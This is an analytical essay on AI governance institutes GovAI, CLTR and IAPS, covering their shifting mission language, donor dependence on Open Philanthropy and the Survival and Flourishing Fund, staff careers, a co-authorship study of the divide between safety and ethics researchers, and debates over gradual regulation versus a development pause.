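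At its launch in 2023, IAPS said it aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted when the Trump administration asked the public for advice on the plan, still promised to mitigate "emerging risks" but put competitiveness first. IAPS also said it wanted to protect "the space for innovation to thrive" and offered ways to "deny advantages to adversaries". Its home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, places its work at the intersection of AI policy and national security. The older concern with advanced systems is still present there, in a featured publication that proposes directing enough AI-driven research towards safety and security.

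| Organisation and date | Decisive words | Longtermism, effective altruism or existential risk | Safety, security or resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2021 | "the longtermist AI governance community" | Longtermism | None |
| GovAI, current website | "threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security" | None | Security |
| GovAI, early 2025 | "help institutions make better AI governance decisions" | None | None |
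| GovAI, early 2026 | "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI" | None | None |
| CLTR, 2021 | "extreme risks" | None | Resilience, in its name |
| CLTR, 2023 | "transform global resilience to extreme risks" | None | Resilience |
| IAPS, 2023 | "reducing risks related to the development & deployment of advanced AI systems" | None | None |
| IAPS, 2025 | "enhances national competitiveness and mitigates emerging risks" | None | None |
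| IAPS, later website | "the intersection of AI policy and national security" | None | Security |

GovAI wrote its 2021 notice for effective altruists and IAPS wrote its 2025 submission for the White House, so the contrast between them partly reflects their different audiences. A fairer test of change over time would compare what one organisation told the same audience in different years. GovAI's two annual reports come closest to this, and they differ little.

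### GovAI's current research

GovAI's work on biological weapons shows what its focus on security means in practice. In a December 2025 GovAI report, Luca Righetti asked what a model's test results imply about the danger of an attack. He considered a case in which AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

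That rise of 0.85 percentage points would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. That works out to an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085) and roughly $8 million per death. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and gave similar central estimates, though all were very uncertain.

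Greaves and MacAskill also multiplied a small probability by a large number of lives in their case for longtermism. Their totals included at least 10¹⁴ future lives, while Righetti counts the deaths expected in a single year. A health ministry could compare Righetti's figure with the price of a vaccine stockpile without taking a view on future generations.

GovAI also still works on some of its older concerns, but describes them more plainly. Its researchers found problems with company policies that let a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model. FHI described the same danger in its 2013 racing model, in which a developer with a close rival takes fewer precautions.

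Other projects have little to do with catastrophe. One found that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks done by an American company's workforce, or 47% if companies partly built the models into their other software. A randomised trial found that AI tools made people 34% to 140% more productive at most of the legal tasks it tested. Another report found that a 100-megawatt data centre would cost a similar amount in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, so American companies' interest in building in the Emirates probably has other causes, such as subsidies or delays at home.

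GovAI planned to add several subjects in 2026, including how societies can cope with AI's harms, how AI could increase economic growth, how governments and armies use AI, and what happens when AI automates AI research. The last two were already prominent in Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

### Washington and the demand for fellowships

In 2024 GovAI spent comparatively little time on American policy, working mainly with the government's standards institute and on export controls. It expanded this work in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term. It held its first fellowship in Washington that October, took on two visiting researchers to work on American policy, and advised officials on promoting exports and measuring AI's effects on jobs. For 2026 GovAI planned to open an office in Washington, run a bigger fellowship there and offer a part-time course for congressional and executive staff. Its researchers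 would also study how to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan and keep the United States competitive in AI.

Applications for GovAI's three-month fellowships nearly doubled in 2025, to 18,000. GovAI has offered more places since 2023, but not nearly enough to meet demand.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
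| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |

The 2025 report gives 81 fellows in one place and 74 in another, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. Muehlhauser estimated in 2021 that the world had only a few thousand longtermists. Even if that number had since doubled and all of them had applied, they would probably have been a minority of GovAI's applicants in 2025. GovAI therefore has a practical reason to describe itself in terms that most applicants would recognise, whatever its leaders believe.

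### Grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The table gives grants in thousands of dollars by year of award, from the donors' records. A figure with a plus sign is a matching pledge, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. A dash means no recorded grant. The Open Philanthropy figures stop in June 2025.

| Year | GovAI, Open Philanthropy | GovAI, SFF | CLTR, SFF | IAPS, Open Philanthropy | IAPS, SFF |
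|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,538 | 861 | 1,898 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 908 | – | – |
| 2023 | 3,000 | 121 | 829 | – | 402 |
| 2024 | 3,500 | – | 1,083 | 3,745 | 183 |
| 2025 | 6,237 | 60 (+696) | 527 (+38) | 11,510 | 272 (+300) |
| 2026 | – | 552 (+274) | 432 (+650) | – | 475 |

The table leaves out Open Philanthropy's three-year grant of £4 million (about $5.1 million) to CLTR because its date is uncertain. It also omits two small grants to GovAI, worth about $70,000 together, which Open Philanthropy lists between its 2021 and 2023 awards. GovAI's total for 2025 is higher than the table shows, since Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions a further grant that May.

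Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so GovAI evidently kept its main donor's support after dropping the word "longtermist". Open Philanthropy has filed all its grants to GovAI under "potential risks from advanced AI", however GovAI described its work at the time. In 2020 it also made the connection with effective altruism explicit, when its Committee for Effective Altruism Support decided the size of a $450,000 grant to GovAI for three visiting researchers. Later notices, such as Good Ventures' record of the $3 million grant in 2023, describe only GovAI's research and its training of newcomers.

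The two donors also overlap more than the columns show. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. He provided $465,000 of the $475,000 that IAPS received through the fund that year, and Jaan Tallinn gave the other $10,000. In 2023, most of CLTR's money from the fund came from the Future of Life Institute.

People who assess grants can also have ties to the recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as one of twelve people who evaluated applications for Tallinn's money. He had recently joined the board of GovAI, which won $60,000 and a matching pledge of $696,000 in that round. This overlap shows how small the network still is, though it doesn't establish that he helped to judge GovAI's application.

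A grant from Tallinn is nevertheless weaker evidence than it once was that the recipient belongs to the safety camp. In 2024 he gave $75,000 to FAccT, the conference where many ethics researchers meet. The 2025 round had a separate "Fairness Track", which supported a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University.

### How much the organisations depend on these donors

GovAI reports spending $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy awarded it at least $9.7 million in those two years, equal to 54% of its spending over that period. This is an approximate share of income, because organisations can spend a grant over several years. One of the 2024 awards, for $400,000, covered two years, according to Open Philanthropy (2024). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's unconditional grant in 2025 equalled 0.5% of GovAI's spending that year, or about 6% with the full matching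 pledge.

GovAI could probably manage without Tallinn's money, but if it lost Open Philanthropy's, it would have to find another large donor or make severe cuts. In early 2025 it planned to hire a professional fundraiser and reduce its reliance on a "relatively small number of donors".

A year later it thanked Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many people who had given through two donation websites. The three institutions do not represent a wider base of funders, as Longview had itself received general support from Tallinn. The previous year's list had included two names from outside this group, the Waking Up Foundation and Frank Batten IV, along with several anonymous donors.

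IAPS appears to depend more heavily on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant is worth about $5.8 million a year, 21 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave IAPS unconditionally in 2025. Open Philanthropy began funding IAPS directly in 2024, with $2.9 million in January and $0.8 million in April, mostly for salaries and running costs. Until recently IAPS was a project of Rethink Priorities and did not keep separate public accounts, so the exact share of its income that comes from Open Philanthropy is not available. IAPS had become a separate corporation by the time it received its 2026 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

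CLTR's funding is more evenly divided. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given it about $5.7 million since 2021, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's three-year grant. Founders Pledge also recommends CLTR to the entrepreneurs it advises, in *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*.

Open Philanthropy has promised CLTR a further pound for every pound it raises elsewhere, up to £3 million. This rewards CLTR for finding new donors, but it also makes Open Philanthropy's share of CLTR's funding fall more slowly. If CLTR raised £3 million from others, Open Philanthropy would provide £7 million out of £10 million, or 70%. Without the matching offer, its share would be £4 million out of £7 million, or 57%.

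### Rules on company money

IAPS has the clearest rule on company money. It accepts no funding from for-profit organisations and no other funding that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. Its money comes only from nonprofit philanthropic organisations and individuals. GovAI said when it relaunched in 2021 that it did not currently accept money from private companies, and it names no company among its donors for 2024 or 2025. Some of its 2024 donors were anonymous, so outsiders cannot fully confirm that none were companies. CLTR's recorded grants come from foundations, charitable funds and individuals, but this doesn't prove that it has a rule against company money.

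A ban on company money prevents an AI developer from threatening to withdraw its support after a critical report. It offers less protection against the influence of individual donors, who may own shares in AI companies, and does not cover other ties to the industry, such as GovAI's advice to companies on their safety frameworks.

### Why the wording changed

People at these organisations may have changed their minds, become wary of effective altruism's reputation after FTX collapsed, or chosen words that appeal to officials who care about security. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

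A researcher might change their values and come to think that future generations matter less. Another might keep the same values but come to expect transformative AI so soon that the danger to people now alive is enough to justify the work. Garfinkel's 2026 letter fits the second case, since he writes that AI is already transforming the world. Nothing in the letter suggests that he or his colleagues have rejected longtermism.

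The best evidence of a change in values would be a leader's own account of it, or a decision to drop work that only a longtermist would want. The second is hard to find because GovAI did little such work even when it openly addressed longtermists. Almost every question in Dafoe's 2018 agenda could also interest someone who cared only about the next twenty years.

CLTR was already writing about "extreme risks" seventeen months before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so the scandal cannot explain its wording. IAPS opened after the bankruptcy and has no earlier mission statement for comparison. GovAI is the most likely to have changed its language because of the scandal, since it used the word "longtermist" in 2021 and does not use it in its recent mission statements. Copies of its website from just before and just after the bankruptcy would show whether the language changed soon afterwards,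 as it should have if fear of scandal were the main cause.

Some of GovAI's practices suggest that it is not determined to hide its connections. It invites donations through Giving What We Can, which Ord founded with MacAskill's help, and it thanks its largest donors by name. But those donors already publish their grants, and an organisation can avoid a damaging label without keeping its history secret. CLTR's grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund passed through the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2021 and 2022, and through Founders Pledge from 2023. The change could reflect caution after FTX, or Effective Ventures' decision to stop housing so many projects.

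The evidence that the organisations adapted to officials is stronger. IAPS began to emphasise competitiveness and adversaries when addressing the Trump administration, more than two years after FTX failed. The British government made a similar change when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. GovAI says openly that it wants more of its research to be "relevant to and tailored for US policymakers". Its new projects on exports, jobs and data centres suggest that it has changed what it studies as well as how it describes itself.

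GovAI's current language emphasises security, which was always part of its work and not something it took up merely to please officials. Dafoe came to AI from the study of war, and the programme's first widely read report, in 2018, was about criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. Both officials concerned with national security and longtermists worried about extinction could have found it useful.

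Comparing what the same leaders tell effective altruists and officials at about the same time would be the most direct way to separate the explanations. If they still made longtermist arguments to effective altruists, their values had probably not changed. In an early example, supporters of the windfall clause made a longtermist case for it only to effective altruists. This was before the FTX scandal and Trump's second term, so neither is needed to explain why people in this network make different arguments to different audiences. For CLTR and IAPS, adaptation is the best-supported explanation. For GovAI, the public record cannot show whether its leaders stopped writing "longtermist" because of FTX, because of their new readers, or because they thought they no longer needed the word to make the case for their work.

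## Careers, working ties and policy positions up to 2026

People in this network often change employers and keep working with former colleagues, so their careers can reveal ties that mission statements and accounts leave out. But a job at an AI company or in a ministry doesn't show what someone believes.

### Six careers

| Person | Earlier posts | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Political scientist at Yale; founded GovAI | Google DeepMind since 2021, now as director of frontier safety and governance |
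| Jade Leung | Helped to found and lead GovAI; OpenAI | UK government since 2023, including as the prime minister's AI adviser; vice-chair of the AI Security Institute since autumn 2026 |
| Markus Anderljung | Consultant at EY Sweden; GovAI; secondment to the UK Cabinet Office | GovAI's director of policy and research; vice-chair for the EU code of practice, 2024 to 2025 |
| Lennart Heim | GovAI | RAND, January 2024 to December 2025; now independent |
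| Jess Whittlestone | Research centres in Cambridge | CLTR's head of AI policy from March 2022 |
| Jason Matheny | Oxford, IARPA, Georgetown's security centre, the White House | President of RAND since July 2022 |

Before he turned to AI, Dafoe studied peace between great powers and how concern for reputation and honour can lead to war, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. His thinking about AI is unusually well documented because he wrote his 2020 essay mainly for longtermists and advised them on how to build the field. After moving to DeepMind, he stayed on GovAI's advisory board until a formal board of directors replaced it in 2024, and GovAI still listed him as an affiliate in 2025.

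Leung has held the most senior government post of the GovAI founders. In September 2026 she gave up her full-time jobs as the prime minister's adviser and the AI Security Institute's technology chief because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The AI minister credited her with building up the institute, with an AI agreement with Ukraine, and with setting up AI Growth Zones across the country. A prime minister's adviser has to work on economic growth whatever her own priorities are, so these tasks are weak evidence of why she entered the field. She was still in touch with GovAI in November 2025, when she spoke at its London event on the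 two years since the Bletchley summit.

Heim's career shows how hard it can be to assign work to one organisation. RAND employed him from January 2024, according to its *Forecasting Like a Pro*, while GovAI kept him as an adjunct fellow. GovAI lists his May 2024 paper on compute thresholds among its publications for that year, along with a RAND working paper on chips that he co-wrote. Counting each institute's output separately could therefore count the same work twice. Heim now studies semiconductors and AI policy in Washington and still advises governments and AI companies, according to his personal website. He told RAND that he took up forecasting because of "my interest in developing evidence-based policy recommendations", which people in either camp could share.

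Matheny worked for the World Bank and Oxford before joining the US intelligence agencies' research body, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). When he took over RAND, he wanted to make democracies more competitive, prevent technological disaster and stop "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts in public life, according to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022). Preventing technological disaster had also been a priority for FHI, while many Washington think tanks would share the other two goals. Matheny was still RAND's president when RAND (2026) announced new trustees in April 2026, at least nineteen months after Senator Cruz's letter about RAND's role in Biden's order.

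Anderljung and Whittlestone kept closer ties to the institutes. Both were lead authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and GovAI listed Whittlestone as an affiliate after she joined CLTR. Anderljung also belongs to an OECD expert group on the future of AI and holds an adjunct fellowship at the Center for a New American Security. Their official biographies list their posts and research subjects but don't explain why they chose them.

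### GovAI's board and affiliates

When GovAI formed its board of directors, it lost a direct link to an AI company and another to its largest donor. Dafoe, who worked at DeepMind, did not become a director, and neither did Ajeya Cotra, who had joined the advisory board while working at Open Philanthropy. According to its 2024 report, GovAI vetted dozens of candidates for new seats and invited Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Despite this wide search, all five directors had earlier ties to GovAI or FHI. Ding had written the Oxford programme's report on China, Ó hÉigeartaigh had been FHI's administrator, and Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came from the old advisory board.

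GovAI's affiliates are more varied. Its *Team* page listed 22 in 2025. Four worked at Google DeepMind, and others at RAND, CLTR and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. But the list also included the chief of cabinet to Finland's president, a fellow of the European Council on Foreign Relations and the head of digital policy at Demos, a British think tank.

Two of the affiliates also have ties to ethics research. William Isaac works on DeepMind's ethics and society team. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, studies how safety and ethics researchers treat one another. Bo and colleagues report that Kasirzadeh and a co-author found four patterns: open confrontation, avoidance, peaceful but separate work, and attempts to build bridges while remaining critical. They want more places for productive exchanges between the two groups. GovAI does not define "affiliate",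 so the title may mean only occasional collaboration.

### Where GovAI's fellows go

GovAI's three-month fellowships have created many more working ties than its own staff could. GovAI names some of the employers its fellows joined but doesn't say how many fellows each hired.

| Type of employer | Named for 2024 fellows | Named for 2025 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Government | UK technology department, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | UK AI Security Institute |
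| Think tanks and nonprofits | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, Safe AI Forum |
| Industry | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |

About 60% of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, according to GovAI's 2025 report. Most of the others are studying for degrees, hold temporary jobs or work in other fields. If the 60% rate applied to the 36 fellows of 2024, about 22 of them would have longer-term jobs in AI governance.

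GovAI also offers researchers one-year posts, which 14 people held in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Some later joined the EU AI Office, Demos, DeepMind, CLTR and Microsoft, and others spent part of their time on loan to the British government or the OECD.

The employers GovAI names include several from the safety camp, such as the Future of Life Institute, but none of the best-known organisations in the ethics camp. They also include the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. GovAI chose which employers to name, so the list can't show what share of fellows enter either camp. It does show that the fellowship leads to jobs both in governments that may regulate AI companies and in the companies themselves.

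In a 2024 survey, former GovAI fellows on average estimated that the fellowship had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. These estimates are weak evidence of the fellowship's effect because there is no comparison group, and GovAI accepts only a small share of applicants, so many fellows might have done well without it.

### How *Mind the Gap* measured the divide

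Joint publications offer a more systematic way to study working ties. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine covered machine learning or language processing in general, and three, including FAccT, specialised in ethics or trustworthy AI.

They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". A language model then read the titles and abstracts of the matching papers and discarded those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper received a score:

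safety score = safety terms found ÷ (safety terms found + ethics terms found)

A paper with a score of 1 counts as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. A paper that matched two safety terms, "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and one ethics term, "algorithmic bias", would score two thirds. In total, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and 609, or 9.5%, were mixed.

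Roytburg and Miller then drew a network that linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Its *homophily*, the share of links that join two members of the same group, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall share of links that stay within a group can be higher than the share for either group, because a link between the groups counts in both groups' totals but only once in the overall total. Suppose there are 277 links among safety researchers, 214 among ethics researchers and 100 between the two groups. Safety researchers then have 377 links, of which 277 (73.5%) stay within their group, and ethics researchers have 314, of which 214 (68.2%) do. Overall there are 591 links, of which 491 (83.1%) stay within a group.

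### Why 83% probably overstates the separation

Roytburg and Miller classify researchers by their papers, including co-authored ones. If a safety specialist and an ethics specialist write a safety paper together, the ethics specialist no longer counts as purely ethics. Under a strict reading of these definitions, two pure specialists from opposite sides could never be co-authors, and homophily between pure specialists would be 100%. Their figure is 83.1%, so the calculation must have placed at least some mixed authors on one side or the other.

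This matters because 51% of the 4,564 people in the network are mixed. Each joint paper also pulls its authors' scores closer together, which raises homophily even if people ignore the camps when choosing colleagues. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had randomly shuffled the labels or rearranged the links. But both changes also remove the effect of joint papers on the labels, so the comparisons cannot separate that effect from a real preference for one's own side.

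Their second network is better evidence. It links papers that share an author and labels each paper by its own wording, so an author's other work doesn't affect the label. Homophily is 71.2%. Since there are almost as many safety papers as ethics papers, random links would give about 50%. The divide is therefore real but less extreme than the headline suggests. Only 46.5% of the links from safety papers lead to other safety papers, compared with 61.6% for ethics papers.

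Roytburg and Miller released their code and data with the 2026 conference version. Another researcher could use them to label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without each other, and check how much of the 83.1% remains.

### A few well-connected authors

Many safety and ethics researchers have never written together, but a chain of shared co-authors connects them. Someone who writes one paper with a safety group and another with an ethics group can shorten the chains between members of the two groups. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains between the two sides and checked how many ran through the authors with the most co-authors. They also repeated the test with the safety and ethics labels assigned at random.

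| Measure | Actual labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The top 1% is only about 46 people. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between safety and ethics depends on a small elite and would be fragile without it. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, and the comparison with random labels suggests that they would be nearly as important between any two groups in it.

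The number of steps between researchers is better evidence of a gap, because safety and ethics researchers are harder to connect than chance would predict. Even so, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group and 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers.

### Governance papers in a two-camp study

Roytburg and Miller have no separate category for governance. They count "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics terms, and "AI arms race", "AI misuse" and "existential risk" as safety terms. They also instructed the language model to put AI governance under ethics.

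A paper proposing licences for powerful models would score 0 and count as pure ethics if its only matching terms were "AI governance" and "AI regulation". Adding "existential risk" would raise its score to one third and make it mixed, although the proposal would be the same. A longtermist at GovAI could therefore appear in the study as an ethics researcher or as a bridge between the camps, which could make contact between the camps look more common than it is. The study also leaves out journals, think-tank reports and papers that have not appeared at a conference, and the institutes publish much of their work in these forms.

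Bo and colleagues avoided this problem in their survey by treating governance as a separate group. They found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less often than others do. This is consistent with governance specialists having wider contacts than safety engineers, although the survey did not examine any particular institute.

### GovAI at ethics conferences

GovAI's researchers publish at FAccT, an ethics conference. The papers it accepted from them in 2024 included *Visibility into AI Agents*, on ways to identify AI systems that act for people and to record what they do. Another was on audits, which matter to both camps. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* covers what auditors need to see beyond a model's answers.

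*Visibility into AI Agents* is limited evidence of new collaboration. Its co-authors included Heim, Anderljung and David Krueger, who all had existing ties to GovAI or to safety research. The paper could reach a new audience without creating any new working relationships.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 involved closer contact between the two camps. Its writers included Garfinkel, his GovAI colleague Sam Manning, and Deborah Raji, who had warned that licensing would entrench monopolies. But the report had nearly a hundred authors, so any two of them may hardly have worked together. Roytburg and Miller criticise the report for largely neglecting bias and fairness. If they are right, including people from both camps did not give their concerns equal space.

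### What GovAI's researchers recommend to companies and governments

GovAI attributes the policy advice in its 2024 report to individual researchers, not to the organisation. A submission by two of them is therefore evidence of what those two think, and their colleagues may disagree.

Much of their advice concerns company safety frameworks. A company that writes its own framework and judges its own compliance has a reason to be lenient. In 2025 GovAI researchers proposed that independent reviewers check whether developers follow their frameworks. With the OECD, they surveyed experts on risk thresholds for advanced AI and found general agreement that several kinds of stakeholders should help set them. These proposals would make companies more accountable, but they assume companies will keep developing more powerful models.

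Several GovAI researchers think legislation should start with broad principles. A principle might require systems to be "safe and secure", while a rule would specify which test a developer must run. Principles adapt more easily as the technology changes, but a company can more easily claim to have met them. Anderljung and four colleagues recommended in 2024 that regulators decide how specific to make each requirement and adjust that over time. In 2025, a GovAI report on Britain proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI, and another paper argued for supervision, in which officials monitor developers continuously, much as they monitor banks.

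GovAI's plans for 2026 included research on how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. This work shows that GovAI's staff are trying to make binding rules workable, whereas the investors behind Leading the Future have spent money to defeat a sponsor of such rules. It does not establish that GovAI's staff supported the state laws before they passed.

CLTR's known positions are similar in kind. They include keeping AI out of nuclear command systems and adopting the safety standards and reporting that Whittlestone helped propose in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

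### Chip export controls

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company might rent the same chips from a data centre in another country. In 2024 Heim and Janet Egan advised on what such renting meant for export controls. IAPS has studied the controls since its launch.

In November 2026 the US government addressed the rental problem with a rule restricting exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Heim and Egan had written about the same loophole, but it was widely known,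 so this overlap is not evidence that they caused the rule.

Support for chip controls is also weak evidence of which camp someone belongs to. Someone worried about human extinction might want them because they slow a race or make large AI projects easier to monitor. The Trump administration justifies them on national security grounds, and the same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's wider system of chip controls, which nobody had enforced. GovAI's staff have advised American officials on how to both promote and restrict AI exports. Doing both fits the aim of keeping the United States ahead while denying its rivals the best chips, but it would make little sense for someone who wanted AI development to stop everywhere.

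### The demand for a halt

In March 2026 protesters held a demonstration called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. One demand was that chief executives promise to pause development if everyone else did. This condition addresses the problem in FHI's racing model, where a leader who alone takes more precautions may lose to a less careful rival.

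The speakers included Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings helped found the safety camp, had long treated public persuasion as a distraction. They have since written a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders.

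GovAI's work has a different aim. No title in its 2024 and 2025 publication lists proposes a halt. In his 2026 letter, Garfinkel asks how decision-makers can ensure that valuable AI systems are "developed quickly and adopted widely" while protecting the public from harm. He would be unlikely to put the question that way if he believed the next generation of systems could kill everyone.

The safety camp is divided, so this disagreement does not place GovAI outside it. Some of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 thought the community had made a mistake by advocating an unhelpful pause. Others thought it had ignored policy for too long. Nobody from Soares's institute was interviewed, so the interviews probably understate support for a halt.

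### Have the policy researchers become too cautious?

Some people who share the fear of extinction think the field's insiders have been too timid. They argue that researchers spent years talking privately to executives and officials and neglected the voters who could have pressured both. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that people in AI safety are "not getting anywhere". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that Congress will pass some kind of AI law in any case and that organised groups will decide its contents, so a movement without voters behind it would be left out.

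McCoy and Sherman therefore want alliances with people worried about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Such alliances would also bring safety advocates closer to the ethics camp's concerns. They criticise the safety community in general, without naming GovAI, CLTR or IAPS, but their criticism applies to any institute that works mainly through expert advice.

The commentator Anton Leicht defends the quieter approach. He thinks the community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass movement could lose both. He also expects a broad coalition to drop extinction from its demands, because campaigns against data centres or for child safety attract more people. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. This suggests that people campaigning about extinction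 risk need allies, but also that those allies would have other priorities, as Leicht expects.

Fear of extremism adds to the caution. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organisation gives angry people a peaceful outlet, and notes that decades of climate campaigning did not lead to the violence against oil executives that people might have feared.

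The best argument for gradual measures is that governments adopt them. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws requiring frontier developers to manage or report risks, and none halts development. Even Transformer's essay calls an international treaty to pause the race relatively unattainable for now.

But adoption shows only that a measure was politically possible, not that it was enough. Politicians may have avoided stronger measures partly because few voters demanded them, as the critics argue. Dafoe's 2018 agenda went as far as an international authority with a monopoly on the most dangerous AI. GovAI's recent proposals for outside reviews and continuous supervision are much more modest, but much closer to what a legislature might pass.

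Whether this is too cautious depends largely on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Gradually tightening rules as officials learn from them is a good plan if those systems are decades away. If they are two years away, a regulator that needs five years to become effective will be too late, and even a small chance of winning a halt might be worth pursuing.
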